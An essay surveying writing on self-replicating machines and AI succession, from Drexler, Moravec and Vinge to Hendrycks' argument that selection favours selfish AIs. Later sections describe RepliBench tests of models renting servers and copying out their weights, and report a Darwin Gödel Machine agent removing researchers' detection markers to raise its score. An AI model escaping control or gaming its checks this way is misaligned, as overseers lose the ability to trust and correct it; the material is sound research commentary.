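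The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that assemblers could never work, because their mechanical fingers would be too large and too sticky to place individual atoms. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already build molecules precisely. Their dispute was about whether engineers could build assemblers, and it didn't settle whether assemblers would evolve.

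### Yudkowsky's argument against evolving nanodevices

Perry Metzger, a computer scientist, had claimed that getting rid of Darwinian evolution would be "like trying to get rid of gravitation". As long as competitors had limited resources and could pass on their characteristics, he argued, there would be selection. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, replied that this leaves out how much selection there would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, based his answer on an equation by the population geneticist George Price:

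change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic).

Relative fitness is the number of offspring an individual leaves divided by the population average. The covariance is large only if fitness and the characteristic both vary a good deal, and vary together. Suppose half the machines in a population have arms 10 units long and leave an average of 1.1 offspring each, while the rest have arms 8 units long and leave 0.9. The covariance is 0.1, so the average length rises from 9 to 9.1. If the two lengths are 9.001 and 8.999 instead, the average rises by only 0.0001. Accurate manufacturing therefore weakens selection even when some machines leave more offspring than others.

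Yudkowsky relies on encrypted instructions to keep program errors from passing to later generations, but encryption does not stop machines from passing on faults in their bodies. A robot arm that fails to grab a certain atom might build daughters with the same fault, even though their instructions are correct. He calls such faults "prions", after the misshapen proteins that make other proteins misshapen.

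He doubts that prions would help a machine much. In his example, a nanodevice copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and a variant that happens to carry a helpful prion takes 999.99999 seconds. With that advantage, the variant would need about 660 million cycles, or 21,000 years, to go from 1% of a growing population to half, but the biosphere would be gone after about 109 doublings.

The example assumes a very small advantage, but a fault that made a machine skip its accuracy tests could save far more time. If it cut copying from 1,000 seconds to 900, the variant could go from 1% to half of the population in about 60 cycles. But a new fault begins in one machine. If a million others already existed, its descendants would need about 180 cycles to match their number, and only about 90 cycles of growth would be left. Gray goo therefore grows too fast to evolve very much in that time.

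Yudkowsky doesn't expect much evolution after the goo has eaten the Earth either, because new machines could be built only if old ones freed up their materials. He supposes that the goo would sit there until the Sun died, with less than one further generation. That outcome frightened him more than evolution did, because nothing interesting would ever happen again.

The goo might stay active, though, because its machines could start dismantling one another, as Dneprov's crabs do. Diamond machines would supply both refined carbon and fuel. Burning a kilogram of diamond yields about 33 megajoules, so if building a kilogram of machine takes 100 megajoules, a cannibal would have to burn three machines and dismantle a fourth to build one more. Even 7 × 10^32 machines could go through only about 55 such rounds before one was left. Using sunlight as well could keep the process going much longer.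 It would still need a first cannibal, which good encryption makes unlikely to arise by accident.

One reader replied to Yudkowsky that a dangerous change needn't be complicated. If a separate circuit is all that stops nanobots from copying themselves, one mutation in the code could disable it, just as one could disable a probe's stopping rule. This is a good objection to Yudkowsky's focus on complex adaptations, but it has less force against his safeguards, because the mutation has to be in the code. If the circuit breaks in one machine, that machine may produce too many daughters, but correct instructions will give every daughter a working circuit.

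Another reader worried that software would evolve instead of hardware. Machines that can exchange programs could spread a faulty one without building new machines, and each exchange could take far less time than building one. Encrypting the blueprint wouldn't prevent this, since the machine might be running other programs that it can change.

### Mirror-image bacteria

A more recent warning concerns replicators that would certainly evolve. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and colleagues argued in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, cells made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Nobody has made one, and they thought doing so would take at least a decade.

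Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't reproduce in a mirror cell, many predators would have trouble digesting it, and immune systems might fail to recognise it. Mirror bacteria couldn't use most of the sugars and proteins in nature, but they could use some foods, such as glycerol, whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. As with gray goo, the first danger is growth without effective enemies, which could begin without any mutation in the original cell.

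Evolution would then make a mirror bacterium more dangerous, because it would copy its DNA with ordinary biological errors, and any mutant that could use another food would spread. Drexler's safeguards work only if designers include them from the start, and a cell modelled on a natural bacterium would have none of them. Scientists could make the cell depend on an artificial nutrient, as the teams did with *E. coli*, but Adamala and her colleagues didn't think such measures would be enough, partly because somebody else could make a version without them.

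## Hans Moravec on competition among machine minds

The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to displace people by being cleverer and cheaper to run, and he looked forward to it. He spent most of the 1970s teaching a robot to cross a room. By 1979 it succeeded three times out of four and took five hours to travel 90 feet. He then moved to Carnegie Mellon University, where he argued for the next two decades that machines would take over through ordinary competition, whether or not anybody planned it.

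### People as an expense

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) wrote that evolutionary pressure acts on societies and economies just as it does on organisms, and that the societies and economies able to sustain the fastest expansion eventually dominate. The magazine *Analog*, which had published Anderson's "Epilogue", printed the essay in 1979.

Moravec expected the effect to be strongest in space, where people need air, artificial gravity and shelter from radiation. A settlement with more machines per person can put more of its resources into growth. As the machines improve, the people become a "parasitic drag", and the ratio of people to machines approaches zero.

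Suppose a settlement without people doubles its industry every year, while settlements that support people take two years. If the machine settlement starts with 1% of all industry in space, it has half after about 13 years and 99% after another 13. But by the time it reaches half, the human settlements have grown 99-fold. Their shrinking share doesn't harm people until the machines compete with them for the materials or sunlight they are using.

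### The genetic takeover

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec called the change a "new genetic takeover". He borrowed the term from Graham Cairns-Smith, a Scottish chemist who proposed that the first genes were clay crystals. A growing crystal can copy irregularities from one layer to the next, and when it breaks, each piece carries the pattern. Cairns-Smith supposed that some clays spread better because they helped to form organic molecules. Eventually some of these molecules could copy themselves. They carried inherited information more efficiently than clay did, and in time life no longer needed the clay.

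The theory remains unproven. In 2007 the chemist Bart Kahr and his colleagues broke up crystals of another substance and grew new ones from the pieces. The new crystals inherited the old defects but acquired even more new ones, so useful patterns would soon have disappeared. But Moravec's comparison requires only that a new carrier of inheritance can develop in the service of an old one and then replace it, whether or not the old one was clay.

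Moravec saw culture, which people store in their brains, libraries and computers, as the successor to DNA as the carrier of evolution. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) described learning as a faster kind of evolution than the blind process that assembled human DNA over three billion years. Culture still needs people, but he expected that to end once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, which would leave human DNA "out of a job".

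Intelligent machines plan their successors, so most of the variation in this process comes from self-design, and selection then acts on the results. The comparison with clay also omits an important difference, since humans, unlike clay, can be harmed by being replaced.

### From automated firms to wild machines

Moravec explained in *The Age of Robots* (1993) how firms would come to run without people. He took the story further in a 1995 interview with the writer Charles Platt, published in *Wired* as *Superhumanism*. The process goes like this:

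1. Robots become cheaper than workers, and firms that automate undercut those that don't. Computers then replace managers, lawyers and researchers.
2. The automated firms compete with one another. Ordinary goods become too cheap to bring in much profit, so each firm has to keep inventing new products to pay its taxes.
3. Some firms move factories and dangerous research to the asteroid belt, where minerals are plentiful and regulations don't apply. A small "seed colony" of robots builds everything else, including copies of itself.
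4. A parent firm on Earth goes out of business, and its division in space carries on without supervision. Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".
5. The wild machines turn the available material into more machines. When it runs out, those that get more thinking from the same matter and energy displace the rest.

In the second step, human customers decide which firms survive, much as buyers choose among machines in Butler's market. By the last step nobody is choosing, and the bankrupt firm's robots are in the same position as Anderson's sea rafts after their owners died.

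Any expense that doesn't help a firm grow puts it at a disadvantage. Suppose automated firms could grow by 20% a year if they reinvested everything, and taxes reduce this to 10%. If firms with 1% of all capital escape the tax, they will own half of all capital after about 53 years, even if they are no better than the others at making anything.

Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) describes a later stage in which machines have turned most of the inhabited universe into a computer network. Minds there pay for memory and computing time by selling their work. Those that earn too little shrink and vanish, or merge with others.

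Moravec thought that human minds transferred to the network would do badly. He estimated that a human mind takes less than 10^15 bits of storage, but that a simulated body and surroundings would raise this to 10^18, so the same memory could hold about 1,000 equally capable minds without them. He compared the human to somebody in a heavy diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. A few people might earn a living from human-flavoured art. Others would save money by giving up the simulated body, then replace parts of their own thinking with better programs bought from the machines. Moravec admitted that the resulting mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

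Lem's flies lost their intelligence because it used energy without helping them get more. Moravec's machines depend on thinking to survive, so intelligence persists wherever its benefits outweigh the resources it uses. He also expected less fighting than Dick did, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". That gives equals a reason to keep the peace but offers little protection to anyone much weaker, and Moravec expected the machines in space to take over the Earth eventually.

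### Programs that multiply unplanned

Machine wildlife might appear on Earth first, as software. Moravec's 1976 essay included a design for a computer made of many linked processors. An operator could start it by having one processor send out a "self replicating chain letter". If every processor that had the letter sent it to one more at each step, the letter would reach a million processors in 20 steps.

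In *Mind Children*, Moravec discussed computer viruses, which programmers write and which then spread without the consent of the computers' owners. He thought that viruses might also mutate, so that natural selection could act on them with no programmer involved. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 1990, found this alarming, especially Moravec's comment that "the fun has just begun".

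Computer viruses can't mutate as easily as bacteria, because one wrong instruction usually crashes a program. But in the late 1990s, faults in Microsoft Word sometimes damaged viruses as it copied them between documents, and some of the damaged versions kept spreading. Programs evolve much more readily in an environment built for evolution. In 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray designed a computer language in which random changes often leave a working program. He started with a self-copying program of 80 instructions, and parasites of about 45 instructions soon appeared that reproduced by using their neighbours' copying code.

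Most viruses have changed because people rewrote them to get past antivirus software. This is an arms race, but the variation is planned, as it is among Moravec's firms.

### Taxes, laws and the edge of the atmosphere

On Earth, Moravec wanted to control automated firms by extending company law. Firms can already own property and make contracts, but they have no right to life, and a court can dissolve them. Robots would not be allowed to vote. Human voters would tax the firms to fund pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age until people received pensions from birth.

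Because punishment alone wouldn't be enough against firms cleverer than any court, Moravec proposed building the law into the part of a firm's software that sets its goals, as a much longer version of Asimov's three laws. Such firms would have no desire to cheat, and would be "happy to die to ensure their legality". Police clauses would make them act together against any firm that broke the rules, by refusing to trade with it or by force. Antitrust clauses would make firms split up when they grew too large.

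People would face limits too. Anyone who wanted to become a superhuman machine would have to give up the vote, the pension and the right to live on Earth, in exchange for enough money to set up a home in space.

These controls depend on conditions that exist only on Earth, where firms need income from human customers, governments can tax them, and law-abiding rivals surround them. A wild machine in the asteroid belt gets its energy from the Sun and its materials from rock. It has no customers, pays no tax, and can improve itself faster than the regulated machines on Earth. In 1993 Moravec suggested that the police clauses might grow into a planetary defence. Two years later he told Platt, "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," which implies that the laws would only delay that outcome.

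Platt objected that the police and antitrust clauses were a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first set, and that the whole system seemed unstable. Moravec agreed, and said that writing these laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

Moravec's own account gives two more reasons to doubt that voters could keep the firms under control. He noted that communities that tax firms too heavily will drive them away, so each has a reason to tax less than its neighbours. Governments can try to prevent this by agreement. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a minimum tax of 15% on large multinational companies, but the United States later negotiated an exemption for its own. Moravec also expected firms to understand their customers, who are the same voters, well enough to steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers".

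Human shareholders would also keep their dividends under Moravec's plan. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* later described a scenario in which investors are automated too. Firms might then have no human owners, and taxes would be people's only claim on them.

### Machines as children

When Platt spoke of humanity's "demise", Moravec replied that robots would no more make people extinct than a new generation of children does. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) called intelligent machines "children of our minds" because they would grow out of human work, learn human skills and share human values.

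Moravec also had practical reasons for not holding machines back. Everyone dies anyway, he argued, and whatever outlasts a person does so in children or in culture. He thought restraint amounted to slow suicide, because an asteroid, a new virus or a change in the Sun will sooner or later overwhelm a species confined to one planet. People could also join the machines. In one procedure he described, a robot surgeon gradually replaces a conscious patient's brain with a computer simulation. The boppers in Rucker's *Software* take people's minds more abruptly.

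According to Platt, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

The comparison with children is disputable, because children don't usually take over the planet without giving their parents a say. According to *The Futurist* (1999), Moravec mused that people might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or as pets. Parents may also accept being replaced because they expect their children to carry on something they value. The first intelligent machines might do that, since people would program them, but in *Pigs in Cyberspace* later minds keep only what they have the resources to maintain.

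Moravec replied that future minds would find their origins interesting and could recreate human history in simulations, using a tiny fraction of their power. But competition can eliminate even habits that use few resources. Suppose minds that take an interest in people devote a millionth of their resources to it, and so grow a millionth more slowly in each generation than minds that don't. The indifferent minds would go from 1% to half of the population in 4.6 million generations, or about 12,600 years if a generation lasts a day. The interest in people would last only if it brought some advantage, or if the minds found a way to stop competing.

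Penrose thought the simulations were impossible in any case. He wrote that no increase in computing power would let a machine work backwards from the present to every detail of the past, because nobody could know the present state of the world accurately enough.

Penrose complained mainly that Moravec didn't make clear which parts of the book were established science and which were speculation. He also objected that Moravec assumed the right computation is enough to produce a conscious mind, and pointed out that the philosopher John Searle disagreed. If Searle was right, a machine might outperform people at everything and still feel nothing, and "insentient robots" would rule the planet. The surgeon's patient couldn't settle the question by watching for a difference, because the awareness needed to notice one might fade along with the brain.

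Moravec told Platt that if a robot seems conscious and says it is, nobody can prove otherwise. But nobody can prove that it is conscious either, and his plan stakes the human race on the answer. Competition would not help, because it rewards what machines do and so would favour an unconscious machine over a conscious one that did the same work slightly less efficiently.

Penrose believed that human thought involves something no computer can do, and that people would therefore stay in charge. This is a weaker defence, because a machine could win customers or asteroids without understanding anything in his sense of the word.

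Moravec also distrusted natural selection among programs. He wrote that biological selection had operated for billions of years, and that he couldn't imagine trusting a new version inside computers. But its long history hasn't made biological selection safe for particular species, since more than 99% of those that ever lived are extinct.

The poet Brad Leithauser questioned whether even people who joined the machines would survive in any sense that matters. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for *The New Yorker*, Leithauser (1989) suggested that knowing they will die shapes people's lives so thoroughly that an immortal person might not be human. He also complained that Moravec introduced "pleasure" and "pain" as names for signals in a robot's software, then dropped the quotation marks and wrote as if robots had feelings. Someone who doesn't want to die could answer that changing into something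 else is still better than dying, but that answer doesn't help people who refuse the operation.

### Could governments stop it?

Moravec thought that people like himself had about as much influence on progress as "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". He also said that nobody would force robots on anyone, because customers would choose each improvement for themselves. Both statements can be true, because a family can choose to buy a cleaning robot without choosing to hand the solar system over to robots, and no single purchase decides that outcome.

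Governments could, at least in principle, decide whether robots abandoned in space can multiply, and Moravec's pension scheme already depends on their being able to tax and command automated firms. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space, so the abandoned company division in his story would break existing law. A government could also refuse to license a factory in space unless some essential part had to come from Earth. Like a self-copying probe, the abandoned robots couldn't multiply for long without a supply of such parts, known as "vitamins".

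Supervision would be difficult. Radio signals take about 10 to 35 minutes to reach the asteroid belt, which is a long time for very fast minds. Every state able to launch a seed colony would also have to enforce the rule, and a state that didn't might gain a great deal of industry. Moravec shows that there would be strong pressure to cheat, but not that every attempt at control must fail.

### His forecasts in 2026

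Moravec's dates moved further away as he learned more. In 1976 he thought that computers powerful enough to match a human being could exist within ten years. By 1988 he expected human-level robots in forty years, and in the 1990s he settled on 2040. He admitted to Platt that his early assumptions had been too optimistic. His 1993 timetable measured computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second:

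| Period | Computing power | What the robots can do |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS | Find their way about and do many kinds of job |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS | Learn from success and failure |
| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 MIPS | Rehearse tasks in a simulated world |
| 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 MIPS | Reason as people do |

Moravec's forecasts for computing power have held up well. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to be powerful enough to do so in the 2020s. He put the requirement at about 100 trillion instructions a second, ten times his 1993 estimate. In January 2025 Nvidia released a graphics card, listed at $2,000, that performs roughly 100 trillion simple calculations a second. It is uncertain whether this is enough to match a brain. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy considered requirements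 from a tenth of Moravec's figure to a thousand times more.

Robots have fallen far behind Moravec's timetable. He expected general-purpose robots by about 2010, with a fraction of today's computing power. Vacuum cleaners now map people's homes, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but each machine does only one job. When the company 1X began taking orders for a household robot in October 2025, it planned for human operators to guide the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned.

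Moravec often pointed out that reasoning is easier for computers than seeing and moving, an observation now known as Moravec's paradox. Even so, he expected robotics to be the fastest way to solve the hardest problems, with machines learning about the physical world before they learned to reason about it. Instead, programs trained largely on text could write software and solve advanced mathematical problems while robots still had trouble with housework.

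Moravec's predicted date of 2040 for human-level robots is still in the future, but one of his economic claims has already failed. In 1995 he said that European unemployment was around 15% and that the rise would essentially never reverse, because machines were beginning to support everyone. The rate was actually nearer 10%, and by 2025 it had fallen to about 6% in the European Union.

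## What later writers on risk took from these works

Moravec looked forward to machine successors, but he reached many readers through Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who dreaded such machines. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000, Joy (2000) quoted a long passage from Moravec's *Robot* and urged people to give up the most dangerous research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

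This link is certain because Joy names the book. Other links between the older works and later writing on risk are often much weaker. Two writers may have drawn on the same earlier source, such as Butler or von Neumann, without reading each other, or they may have had similar ideas independently. Taylor and Dorin write in *The Next Evolution* that Butler, Marshall and the early science fiction writers "strongly foreshadow" today's interest in superintelligence. The ideas are similar, but Marshall's paper was unpublished, so hardly anybody could have got the idea from it.

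### Writers who named their sources

The passage from *Robot* compares robots with the mammals that entered South America from the north when the isthmus of Panama formed. Moravec wrote that these mammals displaced nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years, and that robot industries would similarly outbid people for matter, energy and space. He added that taxes could protect people, perhaps for a long while. Joy quoted the remark about taxes too, but concluded that Moravec expected human extinction. The comparison is weaker than either man made it sound, because most of the large southern predators related to marsupials had died out before their northern rivals arrived, and about a hundred species of opossum still live in the Americas.

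Joy also quoted Drexler's warning about artificial bacteria that could reduce the biosphere to dust. He had read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and remembered it mainly as hopeful. When he reread it, he found some of Drexler's safeguards naive, and he thought that the proposed defence, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, might itself attack the biosphere. The fiction he mentioned included Asimov's laws, the Borg of *Star Trek* and Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle*, in which a new form of ice freezes the oceans, but nothing by Dick or Lem.

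In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper given at a NASA symposium seven years earlier, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Nine of his thirty listed sources are fiction. One is a story by Poul Anderson, but Vinge cites it for the idea of connecting brains to computers. The list doesn't include Anderson's "Epilogue", which came out in the same month as that story, or anything by Dick, Lem or Butler.

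Vinge cites Moravec's *Mind Children* for its forecasts of computing power. He cites Drexler for the proposal to keep superhuman machines confined, which he rejects because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his guards would have the equivalent of more than 2,700 years to plan in each of their days. Vinge also quotes the British statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Machines also design better machines in Campbell's "The Last Evolution", but Vinge credits Good with the idea. He treats natural selection mainly as a slow process that thinking has overtaken.

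He also argues that a ban on such machines would only let somebody else build them first. Dick's soldiers say much the same, but the argument was common in the news during the Cold War, so he may not have taken it from Dick.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom credits Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers with an argument that human-level AI is feasible. The argument is that blind evolution has already produced human intelligence, so engineers who direct the process should be able to do it faster. Bostrom names Moravec for this argument rather than for his account of competition.

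Bostrom's earlier paper "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) comes much closer to Moravec's picture of minds that sell their work to pay for memory. In the paper's scenario, competition among artificial and uploaded minds gradually eliminates play, art and perhaps consciousness, because minds without them do more work. Bostrom argued that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this. Lem's machines in *The Invincible* lose their intelligence for a similar reason. This likeness doesn't show that Bostrom took the idea from Lem, since anyone who asks how selection affects traits that use up resources can reach the same conclusion.

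### Sources in common

Butler's ideas reached Joy through George Dyson's history *Darwin Among the Machines*, which Joy quotes and which takes its title from Butler's letter of 1863. Taylor and Dorin trace the evolving machines of the pulp magazines to the same letter and to Butler's *Erewhon*. Joy's ideas could therefore resemble those of the pulp writers without any direct influence.

Vinge quotes the mathematician Stanisław Ulam, who recalled talking with von Neumann about technology approaching a "singularity" in human history. That conversation was about the pace of progress in general, not von Neumann's self-copying automaton, so the mention of von Neumann doesn't connect Vinge with the stories about replicators.

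Vinge uses the clay theory of the origin of life to suggest that new minds might grow out of human ones. Moravec had based his "genetic takeover" on the same theory in *Mind Children*. Vinge cites both that book and one by Cairns-Smith, who proposed the theory, so he could have taken the idea from either.

### Hendrycks and natural selection

The fullest recent argument that AI systems will evolve owes nothing visible to any of these writers. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, lists 87 references, including Lewontin, Good and Bostrom, but not Moravec, Drexler, Dick, Lem, Butler or von Neumann. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, mentions *Superintelligence* for its example of an AI obsessed with making paperclips, which he thinks competition would weed out. His argument runs as follows:

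1. Companies, armies and individuals will want AI agents for different purposes, so there will be many agents that differ from one another.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, modify and imitate what already exists. An agent doesn't have to reproduce itself.
3. Some agents will spread more than others. Lewontin's conditions therefore hold, and the only open question is how strong the selection will be.
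4. Selection usually favours selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it.
5. Competition pushes firms and governments to hand over more decisions and check them less, and people gradually lose the ability to take control back.

Hendrycks illustrates the fourth step by comparing an agent ordered never to break the law with one ordered not to get caught. The second has more options and should usually do better, but this also depends on enforcement. Suppose the lawbreaking kind earns enough to leave 5% more copies a year than the honest kind. If regulators find and withdraw 3% of the lawbreakers each year, the lawbreakers still gain on the honest agents by about 2% a year. If regulators withdraw 10%, the lawbreakers lose ground by about 5% a year.

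The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make a more general objection in "The Selfish Machine?" (2024). They grant that AI development may meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but compare it to domestication. Breeders have often deliberately selected for docility, and AI developers could do the same. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could become very dangerous if AI systems went feral and reproduced without supervision. Anderson's "Epilogue" contains both tame and feral machines.

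Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding. He argues in an appendix that people who choose AI systems under competitive pressure aren't really free to choose, so calling the process artificial doesn't help much. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development is already natural selection. The view fairly describes a firm that has to match its rivals, but it makes the fourth step harder to defend. If every purchase counts as natural selection, selection favours whatever customers and regulators reward, which may include obedience.

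His definition of selfishness is also very broad. An AI that takes over a task and leaves people jobless counts as selfish, even if it has no concept of people, and a power loom would count too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which repeats the argument, similarly counts as selfish any trait that expands the influence of AI systems at people's expense. Selection could favour machines that are selfish in this sense without favouring machines that lie or seek power, so the claim that it favours those traits needs separate evidence.

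The strength of selection also depends on variation, not only on speed. Hendrycks points out that AI systems could go through thousands of generations in the time people take for one. He cites Price's equation to show that Darwinian reasoning applies outside biology. Yudkowsky had used the same equation to argue that selection among nanodevices could be negligible. Selection likewise cannot act among a million identical copies of one language model, however often their owners replace them. Hendrycks answers that users will customise their agents, which seems likely, and he accepts that the danger is a matter of degree.

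### Programs that redesign themselves

In *The Next Evolution* (2020), Taylor and Dorin wrote that they knew of no serious scientific investigation of self-designing machines. The closest work they knew of concerned machines that pass on what they acquire during their lives. Their remark leaves out at least one theoretical proposal, the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. This program would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help it reach its goals. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that nobody found a feasible way to build one until powerful language models arrived, and the versions that followed did not require proofs.

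Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system begins with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. The agent has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round goes like this:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. A high score improves an agent's chances, while having many children reduces them.
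2. The parent studies its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a new version of its code.
3. The new agent tries to solve ten programming problems. If it does well it gets more, in some cases up to 200.
4. An agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The system discards the rest.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the test problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had started making several attempts at a problem and picking the best. Most of these gains did not depend on the language model used in the experiment. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems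 and the improved one solved 59.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without some of its parts. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the improved agents had become better at making improvements. The system also made less progress when it kept only the latest agent, because one bad change then held back everything after it. The best agent's ancestry includes two dips in performance that such a system might not have recovered from.

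The agents differ, inherit code and leave different numbers of descendants, so they meet Lewontin's conditions. But people chose the tests, and the agents can't alter the rule that picks parents. The rule also favors agents with fewer children, a kind of help that nobody gives unsuccessful animals in the wild. If it simply divided an agent's score by one plus its number of children, a childless agent that scored 40% would be eight times as likely to become the next parent as one that scored 50% and had nine children.

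The process resembles the breeding in Rucker's *Software*, except that Cobb Anderson changed his programs at random and these agents plan their changes. It is even closer to the second stage of Lem's microarmies, in which machines design soldiers and test them in combat. Campbell's F-1 goes further and builds a successor with a better brain. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the language model stays the same throughout, while the agents improve its tools and working habits.

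The experiment also produced a small version of Cookling's problem with the crabs. In a separate trial, the researchers asked the system to reduce the agents' false claims of having used tools. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that took part in the work, reported that in some cases an agent removed the markers the researchers used to detect these claims, which improved its score without fixing the fault. The researchers ran the agents in isolated environments and recorded every change, so they could trace what had happened.

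Later systems have loosened some of the limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's clade is, meaning the agent and all its descendants. An agent that scores 30% can therefore be a better parent than one that scores 40% if its descendants do better. Biologists likewise measure fitness by offspring rather than ability. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. None of these programs has to find its own electricity or computers, so they don't face the struggle over supplies that shapes Rucker's boppers and Anderson's rafts.

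### Tests of self-replication

In April 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an AI system would need to spread by itself. Such a system would have to get money and computing power, copy out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), run them on another computer and keep them running. Given ten attempts at each task, the best of five models succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Models could rent servers and write programs that spread, but struggled to pass identity checks or set up copies that would last.

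By the end of 2025 the institute was reporting success rates above 60% for two newer models, although it thought a real attempt would probably fail. Models released since then may well do better. These rates are for separate skills, and the chance of escaping is lower if several have to work in succession. If an escape takes four stages and each works 60% of the time, all four work only about 13% of the time. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises if a program can keep trying unnoticed.

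An AI that escaped by copying itself would be replicating in Freitas and Merkle's sense, but not yet evolving. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so the copies would be identical unless they retrained or rewrote themselves. They would also depend on chips and power stations that people run, whereas Hogan's robots on Titan find their own metal. This dependence would make the copies similar to the replicators in the Foresight guidelines, which can't multiply unless someone supplies what they need.

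### Stories as evidence

Yudkowsky complained in a 2007 essay, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", that when he mentioned advanced AI, people often asked whether he meant something like the *Terminator* films. He argued that storytellers invent events to suit their plots, so those events aren't evidence of what will happen. He added that people who know this may still take the film as their starting point and adjust too little from it.

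Writers also favour machines that fail, because failure makes a better plot. "Crabs on the Island" would have little story if an engineer had limited Dneprov's crabs to eight copies. Many stories about runaway machines are therefore no better evidence than one that machines will run away. In *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin also warn of a possible dystopian bias in the early works, most of which were written by young white men. They recommend the physicist Max Tegmark's survey of possible futures, which includes good ones.

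Fiction can also make a danger seem less serious. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, and he wondered why such familiar disasters hadn't worried him sooner. He took the possibility seriously only when people he respected presented it as a forecast.

A forecast told as a story can mislead in the same way. Hendrycks introduces his argument with two futures that he labels as fiction. In the darker one, firms loosen their rules, people stop checking the machines' work, and selfish machines take over the design of their successors. Each event makes the next easier to believe, but if six events each have an 80% chance, given the ones before, the chance that all six happen is only about 26%. His general argument doesn't need every event in the story to happen, so readers should judge it separately.

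Stories are better at exposing assumptions than at estimating chances. The designers in "Autofac" assume that their shutdown rule will work. Imagining one possible case in which nobody can satisfy such a rule is enough to refute the claim that it must work. *The Invincible* provides a similar counterexample to the assumption that the most intelligent machines will win, even if the flies' weapon is implausible.
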